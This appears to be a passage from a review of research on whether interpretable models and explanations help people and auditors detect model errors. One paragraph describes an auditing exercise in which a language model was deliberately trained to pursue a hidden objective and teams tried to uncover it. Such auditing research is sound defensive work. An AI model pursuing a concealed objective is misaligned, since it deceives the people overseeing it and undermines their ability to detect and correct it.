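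People who saw the formula with two features were better at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow its advice more closely when it was good, and people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model's large errors. For instance, the model priced a test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The researchers suspect that people with more information on the screen paid less attention to how odd the apartment was.

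This result weakens the claim that readable models make errors easier to spot, though the participants were members of the public with little at stake. A doctor could use her medical knowledge to recognize a wrong prediction. The experiment still shows that displaying a correct formula is not enough to ensure that people spot errors. A developer might do better to flag unusual inputs, such as a reading far from every stored case, before showing how the model reached its label.

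*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell et al., 2022) compared interpretable and opaque models in two areas of public policy. Participants were asked to predict a model's output, name its most important feature, and say how well they felt they understood it. Opaque models could be as easy to explain as interpretable ones, partly because extra information about a model sometimes confused people. The study measured understanding, so it does not show which kind of model leads to better decisions. It also does not show that post-hoc explanations are faithful to the model.

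People may not prefer the models that are easiest to check. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) argue that longer rules can be more convincing than shorter ones, all else being equal. For example, people may find a loan refusal more persuasive when the lender gives six reasons instead of two, even if the other four are redundant. A developer who chose rules by popularity could therefore end up with the long rules that an algorithm penalising size is meant to avoid.

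The wider research on AI advice is no more encouraging. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference. Most of these experiments did not use case-based or symbolic classifiers, so the evidence about those methods is only indirect.

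In 2025, Sunnie Kim, who led the work on *HIVE*, and other colleagues reported a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. A retrieved case with a link to the original record is somewhat like a source, so it may have the same benefit, but the experiment did not test this.

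*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) helps to explain these results. In the study, 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI system. They relied less on wrong advice when an explanation made it easy to check, or when more money was at stake. They had little reason to check the advice if doing so took nearly as much effort as solving the maze. A point score that takes ten seconds to add up is therefore more likely to help a busy user than a list of hundreds of matched patches.

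### What is known about auditors

An auditor's job is to find faults, and an auditor may have days to check a model that a doctor has to use in minutes. If people skip explanations mainly because checking them takes too much effort, an explanation that doesn't help the doctor could still help the auditor. Some parts of an audit also don't depend on anyone's judgement of an explanation. An auditor who recomputes a point score, looks up the source of a retrieved case or runs a program to check every leaf of a decision tree gets a definite answer, whether or not the model seems convincing.

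Other faults, such as the asthma term in Caruana and colleagues' model, are recognisable only to someone with the relevant knowledge. Examples like this show that experts can find serious faults in readable models, but not how often experts miss such faults.

The closest evidence on that point comes from a study of data scientists. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 of them and surveyed another 197 as they used charts from additive models and SHAP. Many trusted the charts too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. An auditor with plenty of time could make the same mistakes, so training may matter as much as time. The result also suggests that an additive model's curves are not self-explanatory, even to professionals.

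A 2025 exercise at Anthropic tested people in a role much closer to an auditor's. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then gave four teams up to three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument for giving auditors more than black-box access. But with only four teams, the effect of access can't be separated from that of skill, and the exercise did not compare an interpretable model with an opaque one.

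None of these studies tests whether auditors find more faults in an interpretable classifier than in an equally accurate opaque one. Research on prototype networks has concentrated on building them, and 45 of the 53 papers that Elhadri and colleagues reviewed present methods. A trial could plant known faults in both kinds of model, such as mislabelled precedents, a misleading asthma term or a clue hidden in image compression. It would randomly assign auditors to models, let them all submit inputs on the same terms, and record which faults they found and how long they took. Some models should have no planted fault, because otherwise an auditor who rejected every model would get a perfect score.
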